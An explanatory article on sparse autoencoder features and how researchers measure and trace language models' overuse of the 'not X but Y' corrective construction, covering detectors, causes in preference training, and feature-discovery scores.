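# Finding stylistic constructions in language models with sparse autoencoder features and causal tests

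## What is a sparse autoencoder feature?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, most often a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a weighted sum of a few components, called features, drawn from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Many of them match something a person can name, such as a landmark, a language or a literary register. Researchers use features to study why a model writes the way it does. For example, they can study why language models overuse the corrective construction, the family of phrasings around "not X but Y" that includes "It's not X, it's Y" and "Not X. Y."

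### How a model produces a token

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, its logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(logit of that token) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

The program running the model draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

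Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of the probability, the log-probability, because logarithms turn products into sums. Suppose a model has just written "It's" and gives "not" a probability of 0.2 (log-probability −1.61). If it then gives "a" a probability of 0.5 (log-probability −0.69), the continuation "not a" has probability 0.1 and log-probability −2.30. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities, so it is a simple measure of how much more probable "not" is than some alternative.

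A language model turns its input into logits through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a vector, a list of numbers that starts as an encoding of the token alone. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. The layer's attention part brings in information from earlier positions, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) transforms what the position already holds. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the total into logits for the next token. The vector that produces "not" is therefore one position earlier, where the model has read as far as "It's".

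An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token. Researchers usually train SAEs on activations from the residual stream, but also on the output of a layer's attention or MLP block.

### Many properties in one vector

An activation has to represent the current word and its grammatical role, the topic, the language, the tone, and anything else that bears on the next word. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) starts from two hypotheses about how it does this. According to the linear representation hypothesis, meaningful properties correspond to directions in the space of activations. The superposition hypothesis adds that a model represents more properties than its vectors have dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that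 overlap slightly. The overlaps cause interference, which stays manageable as long as few properties are present at once.

An SAE relies on the same assumption. A corpus may span an enormous number of concepts, while a single sentence contains few (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). A classic autoencoder compresses its input by learning to copy it through a narrow middle layer. The middle layer of an SAE can be much wider than the input, but training or a fixed rule forces most of its values to zero on any given token.

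### Encoder, decoder and what is left over

Write h for the activation. The SAE computes a list of strengths z from it, and then an approximation ĥ from the strengths:

z = σ(E h + c)

ĥ = b + D z = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. E and D are matrices, c and b are constant vectors (biases), and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Row i of E determines when feature i fires, and zᵢ is the feature's strength on that token. Column i of D is the feature's decoder direction dᵢ, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats a feature as the pair of its encoder row and decoder column, because the row reads from the residual stream, the column writes to it, and either can be easy to interpret when the other is not.

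Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ while keeping the number of active features low. The three common choices of σ are ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and a penalty on the sum of the strengths pushes many of the positive ones down as well. TopK keeps the K highest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold that is learned separately for each feature. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses JumpReLU for its SAEs.

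In a toy example, the activation has three numbers, h = (3.1, 1.0, 0.9), and the SAE has four features. Each encoder row is the matching decoder direction divided by four, each encoder bias is 0.75, the decoder bias is zero, and σ is ReLU.

| Feature | Decoder direction | Encoder score | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 1) | 5.0/4 + 0.75 = 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | (1, −1, −1) | 1.2/4 + 0.75 = 1.05 | 1.05 |
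| 3 | (−1, 1, −1) | −3.0/4 + 0.75 = 0.00 | 0 |
| 4 | (−1, −1, 1) | −3.2/4 + 0.75 = −0.05 | 0 |

Two features are active, and the reconstruction is ĥ = 2.00 × (1, 1, 1) + 1.05 × (1, −1, −1) = (3.05, 0.95, 0.95). The reconstruction error is e = h − ĥ = (0.05, 0.05, −0.05). The four directions cannot all be perpendicular in three dimensions, so each unit of one feature's strength lowers the other three scores by 0.25. Here the bias and the cut at zero cancel that interference almost exactly. A stricter sparsity rule makes the reconstruction less accurate. For example, TopK with K = 1 would keep only feature 1, reconstruct (2, 2, 2) and leave an error of (1.1, −1.0, −1.1).

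The directions in the table have length √3 to keep the numbers simple. Length matters when comparing strengths, because doubling a direction's length and halving its strength leaves the reconstruction unchanged. McDougall and colleagues fix every decoder direction at length 1 during training, while Templeton and colleagues multiply each strength by the length of its direction.

At full scale the error is much larger than in the toy case. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. The error therefore held up to 35 percent of the variance, which could include part of what drives a turn of phrase. Replacing h with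 an edited ĥ also discards e, so the result mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of losing e. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) give the remedy in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, which is to add only the change to h: h′ = h + D(z′ − z), where z′ holds the edited strengths.

A strength of zero is weak evidence that a property is absent. Training sometimes splits one concept across several features. Sometimes a specialised feature also takes over cases that a broader feature would be expected to cover, and the broader feature then has zero strength in those cases. A given SAE may have no single "not X but Y" feature, only several that cover different wordings or contexts.

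Researchers now disagree about whether a second network is needed. Part of the case for SAEs was that individual neurons, the hidden units of the MLP parts, seemed to respond to unrelated things, and superposition was the leading explanation. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the best-known evidence for this had been misread, and estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative end of a neuron's range) have one main function. In a follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its language-modelling loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that understanding part of what a neuron does will lead to a complete picture, according to Hindustan Times'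 *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The residual stream is a sum of many components' outputs and has no neurons of its own, so work on it still needs a way to choose directions.

### Two ways to label a feature

After training, features have numbers but no names. The most common way to name one is to run a large body of text through the model, record the feature's strength at every token, and read the passages where it is highest. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20 texts for each feature they discuss. One feature's strongest activations were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker ones included similar bridges and other tourist attractions.

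Researchers can't read the top texts for millions of features, so they ask a second language model what each feature's top texts have in common. Peng and colleagues describe checking the answer by having a model mark new texts for the proposed concept, then comparing the marks with how strongly the feature activates on those texts. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features, and the strong activations fitted their labels well. They found it harder to measure how reliably a feature activates on text that fits its label. A feature whose top 20 texts all contain "not X but Y" may still fail to activate on most instances of that construction.

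The other method, the logit lens, needs no texts. It takes the decoder direction, applies the normalisation that the model itself applies after its last layer, and multiplies by the unembedding:

token scores = Norm(dᵢ) × unembedding

The result is one number per vocabulary token, an estimate of how far the feature pushes that token's logit up or down. This makes sense because the layers share one residual stream, so a middle layer's output can reach the unembedding directly. At layer 27 of Google's Gemma-2-9B, Liu and Deng found a feature whose top tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice", and another with "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust". *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two methods can agree, with a feature that fires on a passage about starch and food preparation and promotes "Food", "FOODS" and "products".

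The logit lens identifies a real effect on the output for features that promote a coherent set of tokens. Liu and Deng removed such features one at a time, each on the text that activated it most, and measured the change in the logit of its top promoted token. The median change per layer ranged from 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features of matched size. But many features don't promote a coherent set. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost none of the features in the first layers met Liu and Deng's criterion for coherence, and just over half did in the last. They set the cut-offs from one layer of each model, so the trend with depth is more informative than the percentages. A feature that promotes no recognisable token can still affect the output, for instance by changing which earlier positions a later layer attends to.

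Both methods have trouble with a construction that runs over several tokens. The logit lens shows a feature's effect on the next token only, and a feature that promotes "not" will also promote it in "It's not raining". Top-activating texts show what a feature responds to, but not how it affects the text that follows. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat every label as a hypothesis, and consider a label weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples. Testing the feature on near misses gives stronger evidence. Here, these would be plain negations and plain contrasts, which should not activate a true "not X but Y" feature.

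### Public feature sets

Training an SAE requires access to a model's activations, so the public sets of SAEs cover models whose weights anyone can download. Google DeepMind (2024) released the first Gemma Scope, with hundreds of SAEs for the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both the base version, which only continues text, and the chat version. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned the SAEs for the chat models on replies those models had written, so these SAEs are a sensible place to look for habits of chatbot prose. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream SAEs with about 262,000 features, of which 30 to 60 are active per token, for work on behavioural traits.

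Llama Scope, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, covers all 32 layers of the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,000 or 128,000 features per SAE. The company Goodfire released an SAE for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Qwen-Scope covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, six of them base models, and keeps 50 or 100 features active per token. The website Neuronpedia hosts these SAEs and others for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 and Google's Gemma 4. Each feature's page shows the texts that activate it most and the tokens it promotes. Visitors can search more than 50 million features and other vectors by description or by pasting in a text.

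Someone who pastes in a paragraph full of "It's not X, it's Y" gets a list of the features that fired on it. The list doesn't show which of those features cause the model to write the construction and which only fire when it appears.

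## How is a construction such as "not X but Y" defined and counted?

To test whether a feature makes a model write the corrective construction, researchers change the feature and compare how often the construction appears in text sampled before and after the change. The detector that counts it may be a text pattern, a language model or a person, and the result can't be more reliable than the detector. A detector that matches only "It's not X, it's Y" would find no cases if the edited model switched to "It's Y, not X", so the edit would wrongly appear to have eliminated the construction.

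### Forms and names

Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, identifies "not X but Y" with epanorthosis (Greek for "a further straightening"; *correctio* in Latin), a classical figure of speech in which speakers return to something they have just said to strengthen, soften or retract it. Cicero, for example, complained to the Senate that Catiline was still alive, then corrected himself to say that Catiline was even attending the Senate. Cicero had made the claim he was correcting, whereas in Boggia's typical chatbot example, "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation", the first claim appears only to be replaced by the second.

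In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) use the broader term "antithesis" for any phrasing that negates or downplays one alternative and affirms another, including "Y rather than X" and "Y instead of X".

A writer can reject X before stating Y, as in "It's not X, it's Y" and "Not X. Y.", or afterwards, as in "Y, not X". In "Not only X but Y", the writer keeps X and adds Y. Some variants don't contain "not", such as "A library is more than a building. It is a lifeline." A researcher has to decide which of these forms to count before running any experiment.

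### Needed and unneeded corrections

*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) sorts uses of the Mandarin equivalent, *bushi X, ershi Y*, into three categories. A use is defective if it is false, misattributes a view or confuses the reader. A use that isn't defective is substantive if Y really replaces X, the context gives a reason to reject X, and rejecting X adds something. Otherwise, it is optional. In an example similar to the paper's, someone says that a faster processor didn't speed up their computer, and the reply is that the bottleneck is not the processor but the disk. This correction is substantive, but it would be optional if nobody had brought up the processor or if the answer had already ruled it out.

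Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled 307 uses by five commercial models, and the researchers audited the labels. Of these uses, 1.3 percent were defective and 52.8 percent were optional. Among 33 uses by people, 33.3 percent were optional, but this sample is small and nobody reviewed its machine-made labels. Redundant corrections came a median of 86 percent of the way through an answer, compared with 34 percent for substantive ones. Two annotators with linguistics training, choosing among the three labels, agreed in 77 of 100 cases.

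Readers agree even less about which uses are irritating. Two of Zamaraeva's team labelled 1,000 uses of "rather than" in research papers without seeing where each came from. One found 1.6 percent of the 2019 uses and 11.5 percent of the 2026 uses annoying, and the other found 0 and 8.3 percent. But they rarely picked the same ones, with a kappa of 0.18 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Zamaraeva and colleagues estimate that about half of the 2026 papers would still contain at least one use that annoyed a given annotator.

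A drop in the count could therefore come from removing useful corrections as easily as empty ones. Researchers who want to improve the writing have to label a sample of the remaining uses as useful or empty.

### How often detectors are wrong

Boggia checked a simple detector, which searches Italian text for *non … ma* ("not … but"), against human judgement. Two annotators, one of them Boggia, marked the genuine corrections in 206 passages of about 150 words each. People wrote 180 of the passages and models wrote 26. The annotators agreed on 66 percent of the candidate labels, for a kappa of only 0.35, and then settled their disagreements to produce a gold standard.

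Against that standard, the detector found 23 genuine corrections, missed 21 and raised 28 false alarms. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are genuine, and recall is the share of genuine cases that the detector flags:

precision = 23 ÷ (23 + 28) = 0.45

recall = 23 ÷ (23 + 21) = 0.52

Boggia describes the detector's recall as high, though it missed nearly half of the corrections. In transcribed speech it found only one in seven, mostly because speakers marked their corrections with other words, such as *cioè* ("that is").

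Precision was 0.82 on model text and 0.17 on human text. Models tend to write the construction in its standard form, while people mostly use the same words for ordinary contrasts, like "It's not cheap, but it works". The model figure rests on only 26 passages. Still, a gap of this size can badly distort a comparison between people and models, because

flagged cases = true cases × recall ÷ precision

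The ratio of a detector's counts in two texts is correct only if its recall divided by its precision is the same for both. If recall were equal, Boggia's two precision figures would mean that the detector understates the model's rate, relative to the human rate, by a factor of almost five. Comparing one model's text before and after an edit is safer, as long as the edit doesn't change which forms of the construction the model prefers.

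### How much more often models use it

Boggia compared human texts with the output of three sizes of Anthropic's Claude, using an English version of the detector without validating it separately. The index in this table is the model's rate divided by the human rate. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the labels "human" and "model" were shuffled at random.

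| Genre | Human, per 10,000 words | Claude, per 10,000 words | Index | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Academic abstract | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Narrative fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal Q&A | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Argumentative essay | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

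Only the results for oratory and informal Q&A are significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, and they point in opposite directions. A strict correction for multiple comparisons across the seven tests would lower the threshold to about 0.007, and neither result would be significant. The human speeches, essays and fiction also date from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. If the English detector had the same gap in precision as the Italian one, the true index would be about 11 for oratory and 0.8 for Q&A, so most of the apparent shortfall in Q&A would come from counting errors.

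Zamaraeva and colleagues compared 4,744 natural language processing papers from 2019 with 1,821 from 2026, many of which were probably written with help from a language model. For each form in each year, they measured precision from 50 matches judged by GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model. The last column compares the two years' rates after each is multiplied by its precision.

| Form | 2019, per 10,000 words | 2026, per 10,000 words | Precision, 2019 and 2026 | Change after correction |
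|---|---|---|---|---|
| rather than | 1.34 | 9.93 | 100%, 100% | × 7.4 |
| X, not Y | 0.49 | 2.01 | 38%, 94% | × 10 |
| not X but Y | 0.97 | 1.26 | 58%, 84% | × 1.9 |
| not only X but Y | 0.79 | 1.19 | 100%, 98% | × 1.5 |
| instead of | 1.65 | 1.05 | 100%, 98% | × 0.6 |
| as opposed to | 0.25 | 0.07 | 100%, 100% | × 0.3 |

Without the correction, "X, not Y" would seem to have risen only fourfold. The best-known form, "It's not X, it's Y", was too rare in these papers to interpret.

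The same researchers had models write papers from real titles and abstracts, then revise them in response to a review. When GPT-6-sol revised the papers based on 2026 abstracts, its rate of "rather than" fell from 22.4 to 18.9 per 10,000 words, but its rate of "X, not Y" rose from 14.2 to 19.4. The combined rate therefore rose slightly.

Other studies report very different multiples. The five commercial models in the Mandarin study used the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as people did, though the human texts answered different prompts and contained only 38 instances. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) reports "It's not X, it's Y" at 6.3 times the human rate in some models' creative writing. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), an industry study by the marketing firm Graphite that Zamaraeva and colleagues cite, compared 10,000 human web articles with 90,000 by nine models on the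 same topics. It found "corrective framing", which includes "rather than" and "not just", 12 times as often in GPT-6 Astra's articles as in the human ones. A later update, also titled *AI Tells* (Graphite, 2026), reports "is more than a … it" at 98 times the human rate in Claude Opus 5.5.

These figures are compatible because each study counts different forms in different genres. A very specific phrase can also have a huge multiple because people almost never write it. The construction is still uncommon on the web as a whole. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) reports that "it's not just X, it's Y" and similar phrasings rose from 0.87 per 10,000 words in January 2023 to 2.36 in January 2026.

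Some open-weight models, the only kind with public SAEs, rarely use the construction. In the Mandarin study, ten of twelve open checkpoints with 7 to 8 billion parameters used it less than the human reference did. But in experiments on reducing the construction, Boggia counted about 75 instances per 10,000 words in Italian text by the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 12 to 14 for people. A model's own rate is therefore worth measuring before searching its features.

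### Why models overuse it

Boggia first suggests that models learn the construction from web text full of advertising and motivational posts, where it is common. Boggia calls this plausible but hasn't measured it. Boggia thinks the second cause, human raters rewarding answers that sound confident, is probably decisive. This extrapolates from research on single words such as "delve", and Boggia did not compare models before and after training on ratings. Boggia gives a smaller role to models' inability to delete a word they have written. A well-trained model usually writes the intended word the first time, so it rarely needs to correct itself.

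The two October 2026 studies tested the role of ratings more directly. Most chatbots first go through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to imitate example answers. They then go through preference training, in which they learn from pairs of answers ranked by people or other models, often through a reward model that learns to predict the rankings.

Zamaraeva and colleagues analysed four public collections of ranked pairs of answers, adjusting for length. Answers with "not only X but Y" had 13 to 41 percent higher odds of being ranked above the other answer. Answers with "rather than" had 24 and 37 percent higher odds in the two human-ranked collections. Plain "not X but Y" had a clear advantage in only one collection, and answers with it had lower odds in both model-ranked collections. The team also used four reward models to compare sentences containing a "rather than" clause with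 versions containing a different clause of the same length. Each model scored the original higher in 67 to 71 percent of cases. All four models belong to one family, and the content of the clause may explain part of the preference.

Three of five reward models also favoured corrections that served no purpose. Peng, Jing and colleagues took uses they had classed as optional and reversed the order to "Y, not X". The three models preferred the original in 68 to 77 percent of the comparisons that weren't ties. Two language models acting as judges also preferred to keep a correction when the context gave no reason for it, though one did so only slightly. Neither preferred it more strongly when the correction was needed.

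It is less clear that training turns this preference into a habit. The Mandarin construction became more frequent after supervised fine-tuning in five open model families, and again after preference training in the two families where the researchers could check. However, the rates were low, and excluding truncated answers reversed the increase after fine-tuning in one family. In the ranked answer pairs used for preference training in those two families, the construction had no clear effect on which answer was preferred after adjusting for length and the share of Chinese text. One of the two was Tülu 3, whose training stages are published. Zamaraeva and colleagues found no sign that preference training made "rather than" more common in its English papers.

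Another reason they suggest is that rejecting a stronger claim is an easy way to look careful. In a collection of answers by models from 2023, an instruction to be honest raised the odds of "not X but Y" by 34 percent and lowered the odds of "not only X but Y" by 32 percent, compared with an instruction to be helpful. Ratings have the best support as a cause, but all of this evidence is indirect. As a stronger test, Peng, Jing and colleagues propose retraining the same model on the same ranked pairs with only the construction edited.

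### Pairs of completions from one prefix

To study features, a researcher needs examples where the same model, in the same situation, uses the construction and examples where it doesn't. These usually start from a prefix, which is the prompt plus any part of the answer already written.

1. Choose a prefix after which the model sometimes writes the construction.
2. Sample several completions, for instance 50 of one or two sentences each.
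3. Run the detector, and have a person check some flagged and some unflagged completions.
4. Sort the completions into two groups, and drop the prefix if either group is empty.
5. In each completion with the construction, mark the onset token, the token that begins it. This is usually "not" or a contraction such as "isn't".

The shared prefix keeps the topic and the request the same. Completions can still diverge well before the onset token, in which case the two groups also differ in what they discuss. The researcher can avoid this by cutting a completion just before the onset token and sampling again from there.

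Paech and colleagues built a tool that scans a model's output for banned patterns. When a whole pattern has appeared, the tool goes back to the pattern's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. It also records the rejected token and the plausible alternatives at that position. Paech and colleagues use these records to train models to avoid the patterns, but they could also serve as pairs for studying features. If a pattern starts at "It's", the recorded position has to move forward to "not", because "It's" begins many other sentences. Pairs like these suit the attribution method in Dupre la Tour and Mossing's *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025).

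When two completions share every token before the onset, the model's activations on those tokens are identical, and the completions differ only because of random sampling. Comparing feature strengths at the last shared token would therefore show no difference. It is more useful to measure how much changing a feature at that token would shift the log-probabilities of the two continuations.

### Two decision points

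Take the sentence "For this town, the library is not a luxury, it's a necessity." After "is", the model could write "not", or it could write "a" and describe the library directly. That is the choice to negate. After "not a luxury", it could add a replacement, or it could finish with an ordinary negation: "not a luxury the council can cut". Treating "a luxury" as fixed for simplicity,

P(construction) = P(negation) × P(replacement, given the negation)

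Suppose the model negates with probability 0.30 and then adds a replacement with probability 0.60. Here is what happens if an edit halves one probability or the other:

| Edit | Negation | Replacement after negation | Corrective construction | Plain negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Halve the first choice | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Halve the second choice | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

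Both edits halve the frequency of "not X but Y". The first also halves the frequency of plain negation, so it may have affected the model's general mechanism for negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) traces that mechanism to specialised attention heads and MLP neurons. After the second edit, the model negates as often as before, but more of its negations lack a replacement ("but Y"). A detector that also counts plain negations can distinguish the two edits.

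The choices also happen at different tokens. The activation at "is" produces "not", while the choice to add a replacement begins at "luxury" and may continue through the comma, which "and" or "but" could also follow. In "Not X. Y." this second choice extends into the next sentence. In "a necessity, not a luxury" Y comes first, so the model chooses only whether to add a rejection of X.

The model may also partly determine the replacement before it writes "not", so a feature at "is" could affect both probabilities. A researcher can measure the second probability separately by putting "not a luxury" in the prefix and sampling from there.

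## How are candidate features picked out from activations?

An SAE for a single layer can have 262,000 features, which is too many to edit one at a time while sampling new text, so researchers first rank them by a discovery score. This score is computed only from recorded activations and outputs. For the corrective construction, it measures how closely a feature's strength varies with the presence of "not X but Y". The top 10 or 100 features become candidates for tests that take more compute.

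### Four discovery scores

The steps are the same whichever score a researcher uses:

1. Collect passages with the construction and passages without it.
2. Run them all through the model and the SAE, and record every feature's strength on every token.
3. Reduce each feature's strengths in a passage to one number (pooling).
4. Compute the score for each feature from these numbers, and sort.

The simplest score is the difference of means, the feature's average strength in passages with the construction minus its average in the others. This score is higher for features that happen to have large strengths. Cohen's d corrects for this by dividing the difference by the typical spread within the two groups.

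Pearson correlation also adjusts for spread. With z for the feature's strength and y for the outcome,

r = cov(z, y) ÷ √(var(z) × var(y))

The outcome can be binary (1 if the construction is present, 0 if it is absent) or continuous. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) uses the log-probability of a given answer. For a stylistic construction, the equivalent would be the log-probability of "not" at a point where the construction could begin. Correlation needs only running totals, so *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) could compute it for every feature in every layer without storing the activations.

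A rank test such as Mann-Whitney pairs every passage that has the construction with every passage that lacks it. It counts how often the feature activates more strongly in the passage with the construction, regardless of how large the difference is, and counts ties as half. Dividing this count by the number of pairs gives 0.5 for a feature with no relation to the construction and 1 for perfect separation.

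A probe is a small model trained to predict the outcome from the activations. A linear probe multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, and the size of a feature's weight is its score. If the probe has only one input feature, the weight is a rescaled correlation. If it has many and two of them usually fire together, the probe may put all the weight on one, and the other drops out of the ranking.

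Here are two invented features, each measured on four passages with the construction and four without:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths with the construction | 4, 3, 0, 5 | 40, 0, 0, 0 |
| Strengths without it | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Difference of means | 2.75 | 10 |
| Cohen's d | 1.75 | 0.71 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Rank score | 0.84 | 0.63 |

B ranks first by difference of means because of one very strong activation. A, which fires on three of the four passages, ranks above B on the other scores.

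In real data, the choice of score may matter less than the choice of text. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for features that distinguish step-by-step reasoning from ordinary web text. In one layer of a Gemma 3 model, they listed the top 100 features by Cohen's d, by the rank score and by how often each feature fired. Any two of these lists shared 85 to 90 features. But when they used Cohen's d for both lists and took the reasoning text from mathematics solutions for one and answers on general topics for the other, the lists shared only 11 to 32 features, depending on the model and layer. A ranking of features for "not X but Y" may likewise differ between speeches and essays, so it is worth repeating in several genres.

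With so many features, some will also score well by luck. If none of 262,000 independent features had any link to the construction, the highest correlation would still be about 0.4 with 100 passages, and about 0.07 with 4,000. Cho and colleagues put the minimum workable sample at 100 and found that results became stable at around 4,000. When they shuffled the labels to check their method, only one layer had any feature above their threshold. Scoring the top candidates again on new passages is another easy check.

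### What pooling loses

Suppose one feature has strength 6 on "not" and 0 on the other nine tokens of a sentence, while another has strength 0.6 on all ten. Both have a mean of 0.6. Taking the maximum separates them (6 against 0.6), but one stray activation in a long passage counts as much as a consistent response. Taking only the last token gives 0 for the first feature. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) keeps the N strongest features on each token and adds them up over the passage, so longer passages get larger totals.

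The best method depends on the task. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared three methods for detecting environmental, social and governance content. Last-token pooling worked best for the environmental task, and maximum pooling worked best for the social and governance tasks.

Cho and colleagues found a much larger gap between maximum and mean pooling when they used their selected features for steering, which means adding the features' decoder directions to the activations while the model writes. They tried to make Gemma 2 2B refuse harmful requests. It refused 44.6 percent of them without steering, 67.5 percent with maximum pooling and none with mean pooling. They attribute the gap to mean pooling diluting brief signals. However, they selected the features from only 108 samples, and the pooling method also set the steering strength, so the choice of features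 may not explain the whole gap.

Maximum pooling suits a construction that takes up a few tokens of a long answer, but it discards the position of the maximum. A feature that fires just before "not" could have helped start the construction, yet it can get the same score as a feature that fires only on the full stop after Y, when the construction is already complete.

A probe that reads only one fixed position can miss features that fire elsewhere. Guo and colleagues tested probes that read only the last token of the prompt. For about a third of the features they had selected in GPT-2 and two Gemma models, the probe predicted that removing the feature would have little or no effect, but a gradient-based estimate showed an effect. Almost none of these features fired on the last token. Probes that averaged over positions rarely had this problem.

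The choice of passages also limits which features can be found. If completions share a prefix and first differ at the onset token, every difference between the groups comes from "not" and the tokens after it, so the ranking can include only features that respond once the construction has begun. To find features that are active earlier, a researcher can take many different prefixes, record how strongly each feature activates on the last token of each prefix, and correlate those strengths with the log-probability of "not" as the next token. The prefixes will also differ in topic and tone, which may produce correlations of their own.

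The text can come from a different model than the one that supplies the activations. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) ran the answers of ten commercial and open models through Llama 3.3 70B and Goodfire's SAE for it. It took each feature's maximum activation over an answer, then compared how many of each model's answers the feature fired on. This helped show that xAI's Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than the other nine models. The same method could show which variants of the corrective construction a closed model prefers. But the features belong to Llama, so they describe the text and don't show how the closed model produced it.

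### Minimal pairs

Passages that contain "not X but Y" usually differ from passages that don't in many other ways. They may contain more persuasion, more abstract nouns and longer sentences, and features for any of these will also score well. A minimal pair reduces this problem because its two sentences differ as little as possible.

"The hotel was not cheap but expensive" and "The hotel was expensive" are a bad pair for this purpose. They look like a minimal pair and have the same meaning, but the second sentence lacks "not", "but" and "cheap", so a feature that fires on every negation would separate the two perfectly.

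A good pair is "The hotel was not cheap but expensive" and "The hotel was not cheap but excellent". The sentences differ only in their last word. In the first, "expensive" replaces "cheap", while the second concedes that the hotel cost a lot and praises it anyway. If a feature fires only on the first kind of sentence across many such pairs with different final words, it is responding to the correction. The activations are identical up to and including "but", so comparing them can find only features that fire once the correction is complete.

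### LinguaLens

In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) built sentence pairs for 145 linguistic phenomena chosen from textbooks, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, ranging from the past tense to politeness and metaphor. For each phenomenon they made 50 pairs by writing five by hand, expanding the set with a language model and then editing it. The two sentences in a pair were meant to differ by a minimal edit that removes the phenomenon, keeps the meaning and leaves a grammatical sentence.

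They ran the pairs through Llama 3.1 8B, with an SAE on each of its 32 layers. For every feature they averaged the difference in strength between the two sentences of a pair, and kept the quarter of features with the largest differences in either direction. They then called a feature "on" if its strength reached a threshold, and computed two probabilities:

PS = P(on with the phenomenon, given off without it)

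PN = P(off without the phenomenon, given on with it)

The final score, FRC, is the harmonic mean of PS and PN, 2 × PS × PN ÷ (PS + PN), so it is low if either is low. For example, suppose a feature is tested on 50 pairs of sentences. In 30 pairs it is on only in the sentence with the phenomenon, in 10 it is on in both, in 8 it is off in both, and in 2 it is on only in the other sentence. Then PS = 30 ÷ 38 = 0.79, PN = 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 and FRC = 0.77.

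The probability of sufficiency (PS) and the probability of necessity (PN) measure the causal effect of editing a sentence on a feature. They don't measure the feature's effect on what the model writes, and Guo and colleagues prove that discovery scores in general can't determine that effect.

GPT-4o examined the ten features with the highest FRC for each phenomenon and layer, and kept those whose activations fitted the phenomenon. Three linguists reviewed 290 of its decisions and agreed with 279. The retained features had these average scores:

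| Level | English FRC | Chinese FRC |
|---|---|---|
| Morphology (word forms) | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Syntax | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Semantics | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Pragmatics (language in use) | 0.79 | 0.70 |

Jing and colleagues computed the scores on the same pairs they used to choose the features, so the scores are probably somewhat too high. Some pairs also break the team's rules. In one, "He was able to stabilize the situation" becomes "He was able to stable the situation", so a feature that responds to grammatical errors could be mistaken for one that responds to verb endings.

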